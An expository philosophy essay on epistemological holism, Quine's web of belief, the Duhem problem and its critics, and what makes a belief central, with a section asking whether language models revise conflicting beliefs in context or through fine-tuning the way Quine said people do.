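# Epistemological holism, core and peripheral beliefs, and whether language models share that structure

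## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemological holism is the view that evidence bears on groups of beliefs rather than on single beliefs. It goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in the early twentieth century that physicists cannot test a hypothesis apart from the theory around it. In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to everything a person believes. He pictured those beliefs as a web and added that people give up some parts much more readily than others. Researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, organize what they have learned in the same way.

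Take someone who believes that sharks live in oceans and who then reports seeing a shark in a freshwater lake. The example comes from Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, who collected many such clashes to put to models. Strictly speaking there is no clash yet. "Sharks live in oceans" is a loose generalisation, and one shark in a lake contradicts it no more than a three-legged dog contradicts "dogs have four legs". The trouble starts when the person spells out what else they take for granted:

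- **The general claim (G):** sharks live in the ocean, or in water they can reach from the ocean.
- **The lake (L):** no river or channel links this lake to the sea.
- **The identification (I):** the animal in this lake was a shark.

G, L and I cannot all be true. The person has learned ¬(G ∧ L ∧ I), which is equivalent to ¬G ∨ ¬L ∨ ¬I, so they must give up at least one of the three. They can do this in seven ways (dropping any one, any two, or all three), and logic does not determine which. They could also weaken a belief instead of dropping it. Kim and Thorne's materials include both the blunt denial "sharks do not live in oceans" and the milder "some sharks do not live in the ocean". G also assumes that nobody brought the shark to the lake in a tank, and a careful person might separate out that assumption and reject it instead.

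Most people would probably doubt the identification first, because a fin seen from the shore is easy to misidentify and giving up the report changes very little else they believe. A marine biologist with the animal in a net would be more likely to look for a channel it could have come through. What determines which belief a person gives up, and does the same thing determine it in a language model?

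### Web, core and periphery

A person's belief is a claim they take to be true and are ready to reason from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine thought "belief" and several related terms too unclear for serious science. He still used the word when he described the whole body of a person's knowledge and beliefs, and the subject is hard to discuss without it.

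*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) describes our body of beliefs, the web of belief, as "a man-made fabric which impinges on experience only along the edges". Quine put simple factual statements near the edge, such as the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street. A walk down Elm Street could lead a person to change that statement and hardly anything else. He put the highly theoretical statements of physics, logic and ontology (the study of what kinds of things exist), which have no such tie to any particular experience, farther in. The periphery consists of the beliefs people give up first when something in the web must change, and the core consists of those they give up last. Quine thought a person could revise any statement, even a law of logic, and could keep even a statement near the edge by pleading hallucination.

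Kim and Thorne define the core more broadly, including common sense and general scientific facts alongside logic. Under their definition, "sharks live in oceans" is a core belief, while a doubt about one sighting is peripheral. This rule works for sorting test items, but the belief about sharks is much less central than the law of excluded middle, and a person might give it up without much distress. Core and periphery are better understood as two ends of a scale.

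Revision is any change in what someone holds true, including the changes that follow from an initial change. If the person decides that the lake does connect to the sea, they should also expect other sea fish in it, and perhaps salt. Philosophers of science would call L an auxiliary assumption, a background belief that someone needs in order to derive a prediction from a theory and can blame when the prediction fails.

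Centrality is easily confused with certainty. A belief's centrality is how much else a person would have to revise if they gave it up, while its certainty is how strongly they hold it, regardless of what depends on it. Someone can be quite certain that they had toast this morning, even though almost nothing else they believe would change if they learned they were wrong.

### Three views with similar names

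Holism here means holism about evidence, the view that statements about the world face experience, in Quine's words, "not individually but only as a corporate body". Verhaegh's *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* divides it into two theses. The prediction thesis is that only a cluster of statements, not a single hypothesis, implies an observation. G, for example, predicts nothing about this lake without L. The falsification thesis is that a failed prediction logically implies that at least one statement in the cluster is false, but not which one.

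The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines holism about meaning as the view that a change in the meaning of any one word changes the meanings of all the others. The usual argument for this view starts from the idea that a word's meaning depends on the inferences people draw with it. "Squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", and such connections eventually link every word in the language to every other.

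People often treat holism about evidence as if it implied holism about meaning, partly because Quine's 1951 essay moves between the two. As Block explains in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, the inference also needs the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is its method of confirmation. If that is right, and only whole theories can be confirmed, then only whole theories have meaning. Someone who rejects the doctrine can accept that beliefs are tested against evidence together and still hold that the meaning of "shark" doesn't depend on what one believes about lakes.

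The distinction matters because holism about meaning makes revision hard to describe. Block's example is a person who accepts that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects it. If every inference a person draws with a sentence helps determine its meaning, then the sentence they reject differs in meaning from the one they accepted, and they have not changed their mind about any one claim. Block's preferred solution is to speak of degrees of similarity in meaning, though he concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. Holism about evidence avoids this problem because it assumes that a person can consider the same claim before and after the shark turns up, and it concerns only what the shark counts against.

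According to the Stanford entry, one theory that leads to holism about meaning is that a word's meaning lies in the pattern of its occurrences across a large body of text. This idea is usually associated with language models. Even if it is right, it concerns what a model's words mean and leaves open what a model does when two claims it asserts conflict.

Coherentism is a theory of what justifies a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, it holds that a belief is justified by fitting together with the believer's other beliefs. Suppose a detective believes that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these beliefs follows logically from the others, but each makes the others more likely, and coherentists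 hold that this mutual support justifies them. The rival view, foundationalism, holds that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on these for their justification.

Holism about evidence is also easy to confuse with coherentism. Philosophers often call coherentism "epistemic holism", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) records, and coherentists have borrowed the phrase "web of belief". But the two views answer different questions. A standard objection to coherentism is that a set of beliefs could cohere well and still have no contact with reality, because the basic theory gives experience no essential role. Holism about evidence starts from experience. In the lake example, there is no puzzle until somebody looks into the lake.

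### Connection and ranking

Quine made two claims about the web of belief. The first is that beliefs are connected, so they are tested against evidence together and a change in one calls for changes in others. The second is that beliefs are ranked, from those people give up readily to those they give up last, if ever. The two claims are separable, although the picture of a web with a centre makes them look like one. It is easy to imagine a believer who fits only one.

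Suppose a woman settles every conflict among her beliefs by drawing lots. Faced with the shark, she draws G, L or I and drops that belief. She then revises her other beliefs to fit. If she dropped L, she changes her mental map of the region, expects other sea fish in the lake and warns swimmers. Her beliefs are thoroughly connected but have no ranking. Holism about evidence doesn't rule her out, since the falsification thesis is only that logic leaves open which belief to drop. To get a ranking, Quine had to add principles from outside logic. Verhaegh identifies two that appear on all of Quine's lists, which are to prefer the simpler theory and to disturb the existing one as little as possible. The second is the principle of minimal change, which Quine called the "maxim of minimum mutilation".

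Suppose a schoolboy has learned "sharks live in oceans" by rote. No witness or photograph would change his mind, but he infers nothing from the belief and can't say whether a lake is safe from sharks. The belief ranks very high, in the sense that he would give it up last, yet it has no connection to his other beliefs.

Quine connects the two claims by arguing that people protect certain beliefs because so much else depends on them that giving them up would force changes everywhere. Philosophers dispute how much structure this requires. Michael Friedman reads Quine's web as a flat list of accepted sentences that differ only in how familiar they are. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, replies that Friedman has merged a thesis about structure with a thesis about testing. Some parts of a theory can depend on others without the reverse being true, even if experience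 confirms or refutes only the theory as a whole. This reply seems logically right, whether or not it is the correct reading of Quine. So evidence that beliefs are tested together is not evidence that some of them are protected as a core.

An investigator studying a believer from the outside has to test for connection and ranking separately. Changing one belief shows whether the others that bear on it change too, and forcing a conflict between beliefs shows which one the person gives up. Establishing Quine's "because" takes more than a clear ranking, since the schoolboy would pass that test. The investigator also has to show that the beliefs a person keeps are the ones on which more depends, and that familiarity or certainty alone does not explain the result equally well.

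### Where a language model's belief can change

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each round the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, to make the correct continuation more likely. Whatever the model retains about sharks after training is stored in the weights, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. The context is the text a user gives the model to work from, such as a question, a document or the conversation so far. The context affects the model's answers but doesn't change the weights.

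Here, a model's "belief" is a claim that the model asserts, gives reasons for and uses in inference. The term assumes nothing about whether the model is conscious. Because a model's assertions can mislead, some researchers also study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations, for example to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

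A model's belief can therefore change in two places, the context and the weights. If a user describes a shark in a lake, the model may grant for the rest of the conversation that sharks live in lakes. This changes only the context, so a new conversation without the report starts from the old belief. A developer can instead fine-tune the model (train it further) on texts about lake sharks. This changes the weights, so the new belief can appear in any conversation. Knowledge editing covers any method meant to change a particular fact a model has learned. Kim and Thorne describe some methods that update specific parts of the network and others that supply the new fact in the context.

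Of the two kinds of change, a conflict in the context is in one way more like a person changing their mind. As in the scene at the lake, the model has to reconcile a report with its stored knowledge, and it can reject either. But the model may only be going along with the text in front of it, as a person accepts the premise of a riddle. Fine-tuning changes the model more lastingly, but ordinary fine-tuning on stated claims gives it no occasion to weigh G against L and I. The training adjusts the weights to fit the text, and we can find out only afterwards which other claims changed too. A belief that resists one kind of change may not resist the other. Kim and Thorne tried both, putting their observations to nine models in the context and separately fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences that contradicted what it had learned.

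### How models revise and how they should

Whether language models revise their beliefs as Quine said people do is a descriptive question that experiments can answer, while whether they should is a normative question. Quine's work makes the two hard to separate because he wanted the study of knowledge to become part of natural science. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that this would replace questions of justification with "a purely descriptive" science of how people think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* replies that Quine kept successful prediction as a standard of justification, by which people should accept hypotheses whose predictions come true and revise theories whose predictions fail. The maxim of minimum mutilation likewise both describes what people tend to do and advises them to do it.

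Kim and Thorne caution against concluding from their results that models have an "incorrect epistemology", because holism is only one of many theories of knowledge. Even a convinced follower of Quine has a further reason for caution, since protecting the general claim is sometimes a mistake. If biologists net the animal and confirm the species, and surveyors find no channel to the sea, anyone who still insists that it was a large catfish is reasoning badly, however many of their other beliefs depend on their view of sharks. The proportion of cases in which a model keeps the general claim therefore describes its behaviour. Using that proportion as a score for how well the model reasons would first require settling which belief the evidence counted against in each case.

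## Why beliefs are tested together

The falsification thesis is that a failed prediction does not show which belief was false. Duhem argued for it only in the case of physics. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book on physical theory, he explained that physicists can't set theory aside during an experiment, because without it nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. A physiologist can cut a nerve root at the spine and, without relying on theory, watch whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling. But physiologists also need theory as soon as they use a thermometer.

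### Duhem's argument

Suppose a physicist wants to test a hypothesis H and predicts an observation O from H together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ.

1. H, A₁, …, Aₙ together entail O.
2. O turns out to be false.
3. Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

In symbols, the conclusion is ¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ, which is much weaker than ¬H. A failed prediction would refute H if H entailed O by itself, but Duhem argued that hypotheses in physics don't entail predictions without further assumptions. His argument challenged the view, which philosophers had often held, that refuting a hypothesis is easier than proving it. On that view, a successful prediction doesn't prove a hypothesis, since some other hypothesis might predict the same thing, but a failed prediction refutes it.

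One of his examples is Otto Wiener's experiment on polarized light, which is light that vibrates in one direction. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that a beam reflected from glass at 45° should then interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations, that they are at right angles to the ray, that their average kinetic energy measures the light's intensity, and that a photographic plate registers that intensity. The missing bands meant that at least one of these five beliefs was false, without identifying which. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that physicists could keep Neumann's hypothesis if they measured intensity by potential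 energy instead.

The difficulty remains when an experiment compares two rival hypotheses. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many physicists took this to prove that light is a wave. Duhem replied that the result counted against Newton's optics as a whole, including his assumptions about how matter attracts the projectiles, and that physicists could probably have built a projectile theory to fit the result if they had wanted to. By the time Duhem wrote, James Clerk Maxwell had also provided an alternative to both projectiles and waves in a mechanical medium by explaining light as an electrical disturbance.

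Duhem thought physicists could have good reason to abandon a theory even when logic did not force them to. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years, making one correction after another, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought Biot was right to do so and attributed the decision to "good sense". He admitted that good sense is vague and that physicists on both sides of a long quarrel will claim to have it.

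### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers faced Duhem's problem twice, first with the orbit of Uranus. To predict the planet's position, they combined Newton's laws of motion and gravitation with auxiliary assumptions about the masses of the Sun and the known planets and the accuracy of the observations. They also assumed that no other large body was pulling on Uranus. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path by more than observational error could explain. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity follows a different law so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead dropped the assumption that there was no other body, and each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched near the position Le Verrier had sent to Berlin and found Neptune within a degree of it.

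Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift, but about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, remain unexplained. Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859 and again blamed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. Several observers thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the remaining 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, and physicists stopped treating Newton's law as exact.

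Le Verrier reasoned about Vulcan in 1859 as he had about Neptune, whose discovery encouraged him. Only later evidence separated the two cases, and that evidence also depended on auxiliary assumptions. An unsuccessful search counts against Vulcan only if the planet would be large and bright enough to see so close to the Sun. A determined Newtonian could replace the planet with a thin cloud of dust, as Hugo von Seeliger did in 1906. Logic never ruled this out, but physicists preferred general relativity because it gave the right figure without positing extra matter for the purpose.

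### Quine's extension to all beliefs

Duhem came close to extending his argument beyond ordinary hypotheses. His contemporary Édouard Le Roy had claimed that no experiment could refute the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate, because physicists use the law to define "falling freely". If a body accelerates unevenly, they conclude that something such as air resistance is interfering. Duhem agreed that physicists would say this, but he denied that the law was as safe as a mathematical definition. He thought a mathematician would have to be mad to contradict his own definitions, but physicists had given up the principle that light travels in straight lines. People had used that principle for centuries almost as a definition of "straight", and carpenters and surveyors relied on it. Physicists still abandoned it when they grew tired of explaining away diffraction, the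 bending of light around obstacles.

Quine removed that exception. The dogmas in his *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* are reductionism and the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. An analytic statement, such as "no bachelor is married", is supposed to be true because of what its words mean, whereas the truth of a synthetic statement also depends on how the world is. The logical positivists, who held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience, used the distinction to explain why logic and mathematics seem to need no support from experience. On their view, the truths of both subjects are analytic and don't describe the world.

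Reductionism in its strongest form is the view that every meaningful statement translates into a statement about immediate experience. Rudolf Carnap, the leading logical positivist, attempted this translation in a 1928 book. In section 5 of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine explained why he thought Carnap could not finish it. Carnap assigned qualities such as colours to points in space and time to make the resulting world as simple as possible, and he let the assignments change as experience grew. Whether a given point is red therefore depends on the whole arrangement, so no list of experiences can translate the statement that it is red. Quine said his own holism came essentially from this feature of Carnap's work. The original essay did not mention Duhem, and Quine credited him only in a footnote to a reprint.

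Section 6 applies the same idea to everything people believe, from geography to pure mathematics. Quine treated the laws of logic that connect beliefs as further beliefs in the same system, which people can also change. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation is true. He saw no difference in principle between that change and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

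### The argument against analytic statements

Quine's case in these two sections rests on four premises:

1. If there is a sharp line between analytic and synthetic statements, the analytic ones are those that hold whatever anyone experiences.
2. Experience does not confirm or disconfirm statements one at a time.
3. People can keep any statement, whatever they experience, if they change enough of their other beliefs.
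4. People can have reason to give up any statement, including a law of logic.

Suppose a statement is analytic if people can keep it whatever happens. If they can keep "there are brick houses on Elm Street" whatever happens, and can have reason to give up the law of excluded middle, this test counts an ordinary factual statement as analytic and excludes a law of logic. It therefore fails to separate analytic statements from factual ones. Listing the experiences that bear on each statement separately won't help, because no such lists exist. Quine had already argued, in the first four sections of the essay, that other ways of drawing the distinction are circular. For example, philosophers explain "analytic" by sameness of meaning, and explain sameness of meaning by a notion of necessity that already presupposes "analytic".

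The premise about how to draw the line between analytic and synthetic statements is the easiest for an opponent to reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Quine, Carnap accepted holism and allowed that people may give up an analytic statement, but he described this as adopting a new language instead of correcting a mistake. Quine answered that people change languages for the same sorts of reasons they change theories, such as simplicity and better predictions. This is easier to see with "force equals mass times acceleration" than with "all bachelors are unmarried", because the first looks like a definition but physicists might have good reason to revise it. Quine's answer seems strong, but it supports only the conclusion that analytic statements, if they exist, have no special protection from evidence, which is narrower than the essay's conclusion.

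Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson argued in 1956 that a holist can still make sense of two statements having the same meaning. On their definition, two statements have the same meaning if the same experiences would confirm both, whatever we assume about the truth of all other statements. As Munro (1975) recounts in *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis*, Quine replied in *Word and Object* (1960) that this definition gives nothing stronger than a match between the stimulations that lead people to accept each statement. He thought such a match worked fairly well for simple reports such as "Red" but not for most other sentences.

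Quine's example shows that people have proposed revising logic, but not that they had good reason to. People can also revise only so much logic at once, because they need some logic to notice that two beliefs conflict. But Quine needed only the claim that no single law is beyond revision. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he made a concession that brought him closer to Carnap, arguing that someone who denies a law of classical logic changes the subject, since they no longer mean the same thing by "not" or "or". He still thought that people could have scientific reasons to make the change.

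### Grünbaum's objection

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum attacked the premise that people can keep any statement. He and Munro, who defends Quine, both distinguish this premise from Duhem's claim. Suppose a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A predict O, but observers find O′ instead. Duhem held only that this does not show whether H or something in A is false. Quine added that, for any H and any O′, there is some revised set A′ that together with H entails O′. This does not follow from Duhem's argument. The failure of O does not prove H false, but it also does not guarantee that anyone could find other assumptions that would combine with H to predict O′.

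Some ways of rescuing H always work, but Grünbaum thought them too trivial to matter. Someone can let A′ be O′, in which case H does nothing to explain the result. Or they can let A′ be "either H is false or O′ is true". Together with H this entails O′, but the same is true for any H. They can also change what a word means. In Grünbaum's example, a speaker could keep the false hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Someone could likewise protect their belief about where sharks live by refusing to call anything in a landlocked lake a shark. Grünbaum accepted that Quine's claim is true if it allows such moves. If it doesn't, he argued, Quine would have to show separately in each case that a suitable A′ exists.

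Grünbaum also tried to produce a case in which no rescue is possible. Einstein had argued that physicists can keep any geometry for physical space by adjusting the laws that correct for distortion in measuring rods, such as heat lengthening different metals by different amounts. Grünbaum replied that if rods of different materials match in length everywhere in a region, no such distortion is present, so there is no correction to adjust and the measurements test the geometry directly. Munro doubts that anyone could certify a region as free of distortion without relying on further theory. The doubt seems fair, since an influence that stretched all materials equally would leave the rods matching. But even if this example fails, a rescue may not always exist. J. W. Swanson pointed out that a logician can write infinitely many formulas to serve as A′. Munro accepts this but notes that somebody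 must still find an interpretation on which the formulas describe something real.

Quine conceded most of what was in dispute. In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, published as *A Comment on Grünbaum's Claim* (1976), he granted that his thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. He had needed it only to argue that the empirical content of a theory cannot in general be divided among its sentences. He did not mind if some hypotheses were saved from refutation by changing the meaning of a word, because he was also questioning the separation of meaning from fact.

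This reply answers Grünbaum's objection but weakens Quine's argument against analytic statements. Carnap could say that someone who keeps "buttermilk is toxic" by redefining "buttermilk" has kept the sentence but abandoned the belief. Quine can resist this only if he already has grounds for rejecting the separation of meaning from fact, which would have to come from elsewhere in his work. Laudan makes a different objection, that being able to hold on to a theory does not make it reasonable to do so. Duhem would have agreed, since he thought Biot would have lacked good sense if he had held out any longer.

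### Whether evidence can bear on part of a theory

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour criticized the premise that experience does not test statements one at a time. He objected to the idea that a successful prediction supports everything in the theory that entails it. If Newton's theory entails that Mars will be in a certain place tonight, so does Newton's theory combined with the claim that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon. But finding Mars in that place is not evidence for the claim about Bernini.

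Glymour proposed that scientists test a hypothesis by using their data and other parts of their theory to calculate the quantities it relates. The data support the hypothesis if the calculated values fit it and different data could have produced values that did not. In the gas law PV = kT, for example, P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature, and k is constant for a sealed sample. If a sample fills 24 litres at 100 kilopascals and 300 kelvin, then k is 8. According to the law, compressing the sample to 12 litres at the same temperature will raise its pressure to 200 kilopascals. A reading of 150 would count against the law, but it would have no bearing on a hypothesis about the gas's smell, which played no part in the calculation.

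The experimenter still has to assume that the gauge works and that no gas has leaked, and could blame a leak instead of rejecting the law. Glymour accepted that tests of this kind are relative to background theory. His account therefore does not answer Duhem's argument, but it counts against the idea that evidence bears on a theory only as a whole. One of his historical cases is Newton's argument for universal gravitation from Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Duhem had used the same case to support the opposite conclusion. If every body attracts every other, the planets disturb one another's orbits and Kepler's laws are not exactly true. Duhem inferred that Newton could not have derived gravitation from those laws, and that astronomers had to test the whole theory by calculating the small disturbances and looking for them.

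Elliott Sober's criticism, in *Mathematics and Indispensability* (1993) and later papers, is mainly about mathematics. He argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a rival, by being more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. Competing physical theories usually share the same arithmetic, and when they do, no result can favour that arithmetic over an alternative. Sober also saw no reason to credit arithmetic for successful predictions, since scientists do not blame it for failed ones.

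He also rejected the assumption that evidence for a whole must be evidence for each part. Suppose someone draws a card from a full deck and tells you it is red. The probability that it is the seven of hearts doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is a seven stays at 1/13.

Sober's argument applies only to beliefs that the rival theories share. Newton's theory assumes that space obeys Euclid's geometry and general relativity does not, so Mercury's orbit was evidence about the geometry of physical space. A follower of Quine could reply that arithmetic escapes testing only because nobody has built a serious physical theory on a different arithmetic. That may be so, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that scientists do not actually test all their beliefs together.

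### Moderate holism

Quine came to agree that he had overstated his holism. In his letter to Grünbaum, he had already described it as less extreme than the end of the 1951 essay suggested. In *Two Dogmas in Retrospect* (1991), he regretted his "needlessly strong" claim that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. He now thought his argument required only that clusters of statements share empirical content that mostly cannot be divided among them. In practice, such a cluster is never the whole of science.

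*Pursuit of Truth* (1990) explains how large a cluster has to be. It must imply what Quine called an observation categorical, a generalization of the form "whenever this happens, that happens" whose two parts can both be checked by observation. Most single statements don't imply one, but a large enough cluster does. If the generalization proves false, the failure counts against the cluster, except for any members the implication didn't need. Logical truths are never needed, because adding them to the premises doesn't change what follows. Quine could still hold that people might revise logic, but a failed prediction no longer counted against logic as it did against physics.

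Even in the moderate version, mathematical statements that physicists need for a prediction still belong to the cluster and share in its content, so Quine could explain what mathematics contributes to science without calling it analytic. By then he was willing to call a sentence analytic if people learn that it is true simply by learning to use its words, but he did not think this explained how we know mathematics.

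In *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, Gillies combines Duhem's thesis with Quine's. Like Quine, he applies the combined thesis beyond physics, but he thinks the group of beliefs tested together is much smaller than all human knowledge. He also agrees with Duhem that good sense can make it unreasonable to save a hypothesis even when logic permits it.

The objections limit holism, but they do not refute its claims that evidence usually tests a sizeable cluster of beliefs together and that, when a prediction fails, logic alone does not determine which of them is false. In the case of the lake shark, the cluster contains the three beliefs that clashed and a few assumptions about eyesight and light, but not the person's beliefs about Bernini or arithmetic. To decide which belief in the cluster to reject, the person has to consider other things, such as how many of their other beliefs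 depend on each one.

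## What makes a belief central

Quine thought that when logic doesn't settle which belief to revise, people usually make the change that disturbs their other beliefs least. His ranking of beliefs from edge to core rests on this preference and on how close each belief is to observation.

### Quine's ranking

In section 6 of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine tried to explain his metaphors of "edge" and "interior". He defined a statement's nearness to the edge as the likelihood that people would revise it, rather than some other statement, after a particular experience. His examples of statements near the edge are that there are brick houses on Elm Street and that there are no centaurs. The centaur example is less clear than he suggested, because a live centaur would also contradict much of zoology. Quine placed the question of whether there are classes, the collections that mathematicians reason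 about, farther from the edge than the question of whether there are centaurs, but he thought the difference was one of degree.

If a "core" belief is just one that people are unlikely to revise, then it is trivially true that they give up core beliefs last, and calling a belief "core" doesn't explain why they keep it. An explanation needs a measure of centrality defined without reference to what people keep, such as how much else they would have to revise if they gave the belief up. Quine relied on this kind of measure in a 1950 passage, quoted by Carlson, where he attributed the apparent necessity of logic and mathematics to our preference for revisions that disturb the system least.

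People can also hold beliefs at the edge firmly. Carlson points out that Quine thought people guard observation reports closely, because without them the rest of the system would have no contact with experience. *The Web of Belief* (1978), an introductory book by Quine and J. S. Ullian, treats a report such as "the cat is on the mat" as almost infallible when it is made on the spot about something in plain view. People occasionally set an observation aside because of a well-tested theory, but they do so later, or when the report is someone else's. A resident of Elm Street may be as sure that it has brick houses as of anything in physics, even though little else depends on that belief.

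### Virtues of a hypothesis

*The Web of Belief* lists five virtues that a hypothesis can have in varying degrees: conservatism, modesty, simplicity, generality and refutability. A hypothesis is conservative if accepting it means rejecting few earlier beliefs. Suppose an amateur magician names the card you have just drawn. He may have guessed, but you doubt he would have staked the trick on one chance in fifty-two. He may have marked the cards, but they are yours and he has had no access to them. Telepathy would overturn much of what you believe about the world. Sleight of hand conflicts only with your belief that you would have noticed it, so you give up that belief.

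Quine and Ullian argued that conservatism is a sound strategy as well as a habit. A small change keeps most of the evidence that already supported the system, while a large one leaves more room for error. They made a similar case for modesty, which favours hypotheses that assume less, or that assume more ordinary events. When a caller apologizes for dialling the wrong number, we suppose his finger slipped, not that he is a burglar checking whether anyone is home. Simplicity matters most for the whole system, so people will accept a complicated part if it makes the whole simpler. Generality, or breadth of application, often conflicts with modesty.

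The refutability of a hypothesis depends on how much else we would have to stop believing to keep it if the evidence went against it. A spirit medium may explain every failure to contact the dead by saying that someone in the room is interfering. She can keep her hypothesis after any failure without giving up any of her other beliefs, so it is hardly refutable.

Conservatism and simplicity can favour different revisions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium that physicists thought filled space, and their method failed to detect it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether but needed more complicated formulas. Einstein dropped it and revised the accepted view of space and time, a far less conservative change that made physics simpler. So even a belief on which much depends can be given up if a simpler system is available without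 it. *The Web of Belief* gives no formula for deciding how much simplicity would justify how much upheaval.

In the book, Quine and Ullian also advise looking for the conflicting belief with the weakest evidence, a rule that doesn't mention upheaval. In their example, a detective believes that Abbott, Babbitt or Cabot committed a murder, and that Abbott and Babbitt are innocent. Then television footage gives Cabot an alibi, so the detective's beliefs conflict. A good hotel's register places Abbott in Albany, but only a brother-in-law vouches for Babbitt, and someone outside the three may have stood to gain. The detective should therefore suspend judgment on both Babbitt's innocence and the list of suspects, because the evidence for each is weak.

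This advice and the maxim of minimum mutilation usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a historian's chronology of a whole dynasty rests on a date from one doubtful inscription. Giving up the date would undo years of work, so she will be tempted to keep it, and the maxim alone would favor keeping it. But the advice to the detective seems the better guide to the truth.

### Four things "core" can mean

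People call a belief "core" because they are certain of it, because much else depends on it, because it is general, or because they have to rely on it to inquire at all. "Copper conducts electricity" is more general than a claim about one wire because it covers more cases. A chemist who weighs a sample relies on arithmetic in the fourth way, without testing it. The four properties often go together in textbook examples, but in less familiar cases a belief can have some of them without the others.

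| Belief | Certainty | Centrality | Generality | Does inquiry presuppose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My name is Emily" | Very high | High in Emily's own life, negligible in science | None | Hardly ever |
| "There is a cup in front of me" | Very high while she looks | Low | None | No, though it can serve as evidence |
| "Energy is conserved" | High | Very high | Very high | Much of physics does |
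| "2 + 2 = 4" | Very high | Very high | It is one sum, but general rules imply it | Anything that involves counting does |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | High | Low | None | No |

*The Web of Belief* gives the example of Emily, who knows her own name even though she can't remember the evidence for it. No science depends on her name. But if she were wrong about it, she would have to explain why her parents and teachers call her Emily and why that name is on her passport. Giving up a belief therefore means explaining away the evidence for it as well as withdrawing the conclusions drawn from it. The evidence alone can make a belief hard to give up, even if it has few consequences.

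Physicists came close to giving up the conservation of energy around 1930. In beta decay an atomic nucleus emits an electron, and the electrons came out with a range of energies, although the law seemed to require a single value. Niels Bohr was willing to say that energy is conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carries off the missing energy. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Bohr was more certain that there were instruments on the laboratory bench than that energy is always conserved, although giving up the conservation law would have changed far more of physics.

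Nobody could reject 2 + 2 = 4 and leave the rest of arithmetic unchanged, even though it is a statement about particular numbers. If 2 is defined as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, the sum follows in one line: 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4. Someone who denies the result must reject one of the definitions or the rule that allows the brackets to move, and that rule applies to all numbers. When two drops of water merge into one, people keep the sum and say that merging isn't addition.

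How much a person must revise after giving up a belief also depends on what replaces it. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty in 1997, and someone who learned this late had to change only a few beliefs about the present. If they learned instead that Almaty had never been the capital, they would have to conclude that every atlas they had consulted was wrong, and wonder what else in those atlases was wrong. A belief therefore has no fixed centrality, and any estimate of it has to specify what the person would believe instead.

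### Why logic is hard to give up

Logic is the standard example of a core belief, but Carlson argues that its generality is not enough to make it central. Someone who sees a black swan gives up "all swans are white" but can still believe that many individual swans are white. In the same way, a person could reject the law of excluded middle and still accept "either Tom is tall or Tom is not tall", because Tom is tall.

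A defender of generality could answer that people accept countless statements only because a logical law implies them, so they would lose all of those statements if they gave up the law. Carlson agrees that the change would be widespread but doubts that it would be painful. If nothing else supports those statements, a person who prefers simple theories should be glad to drop them.

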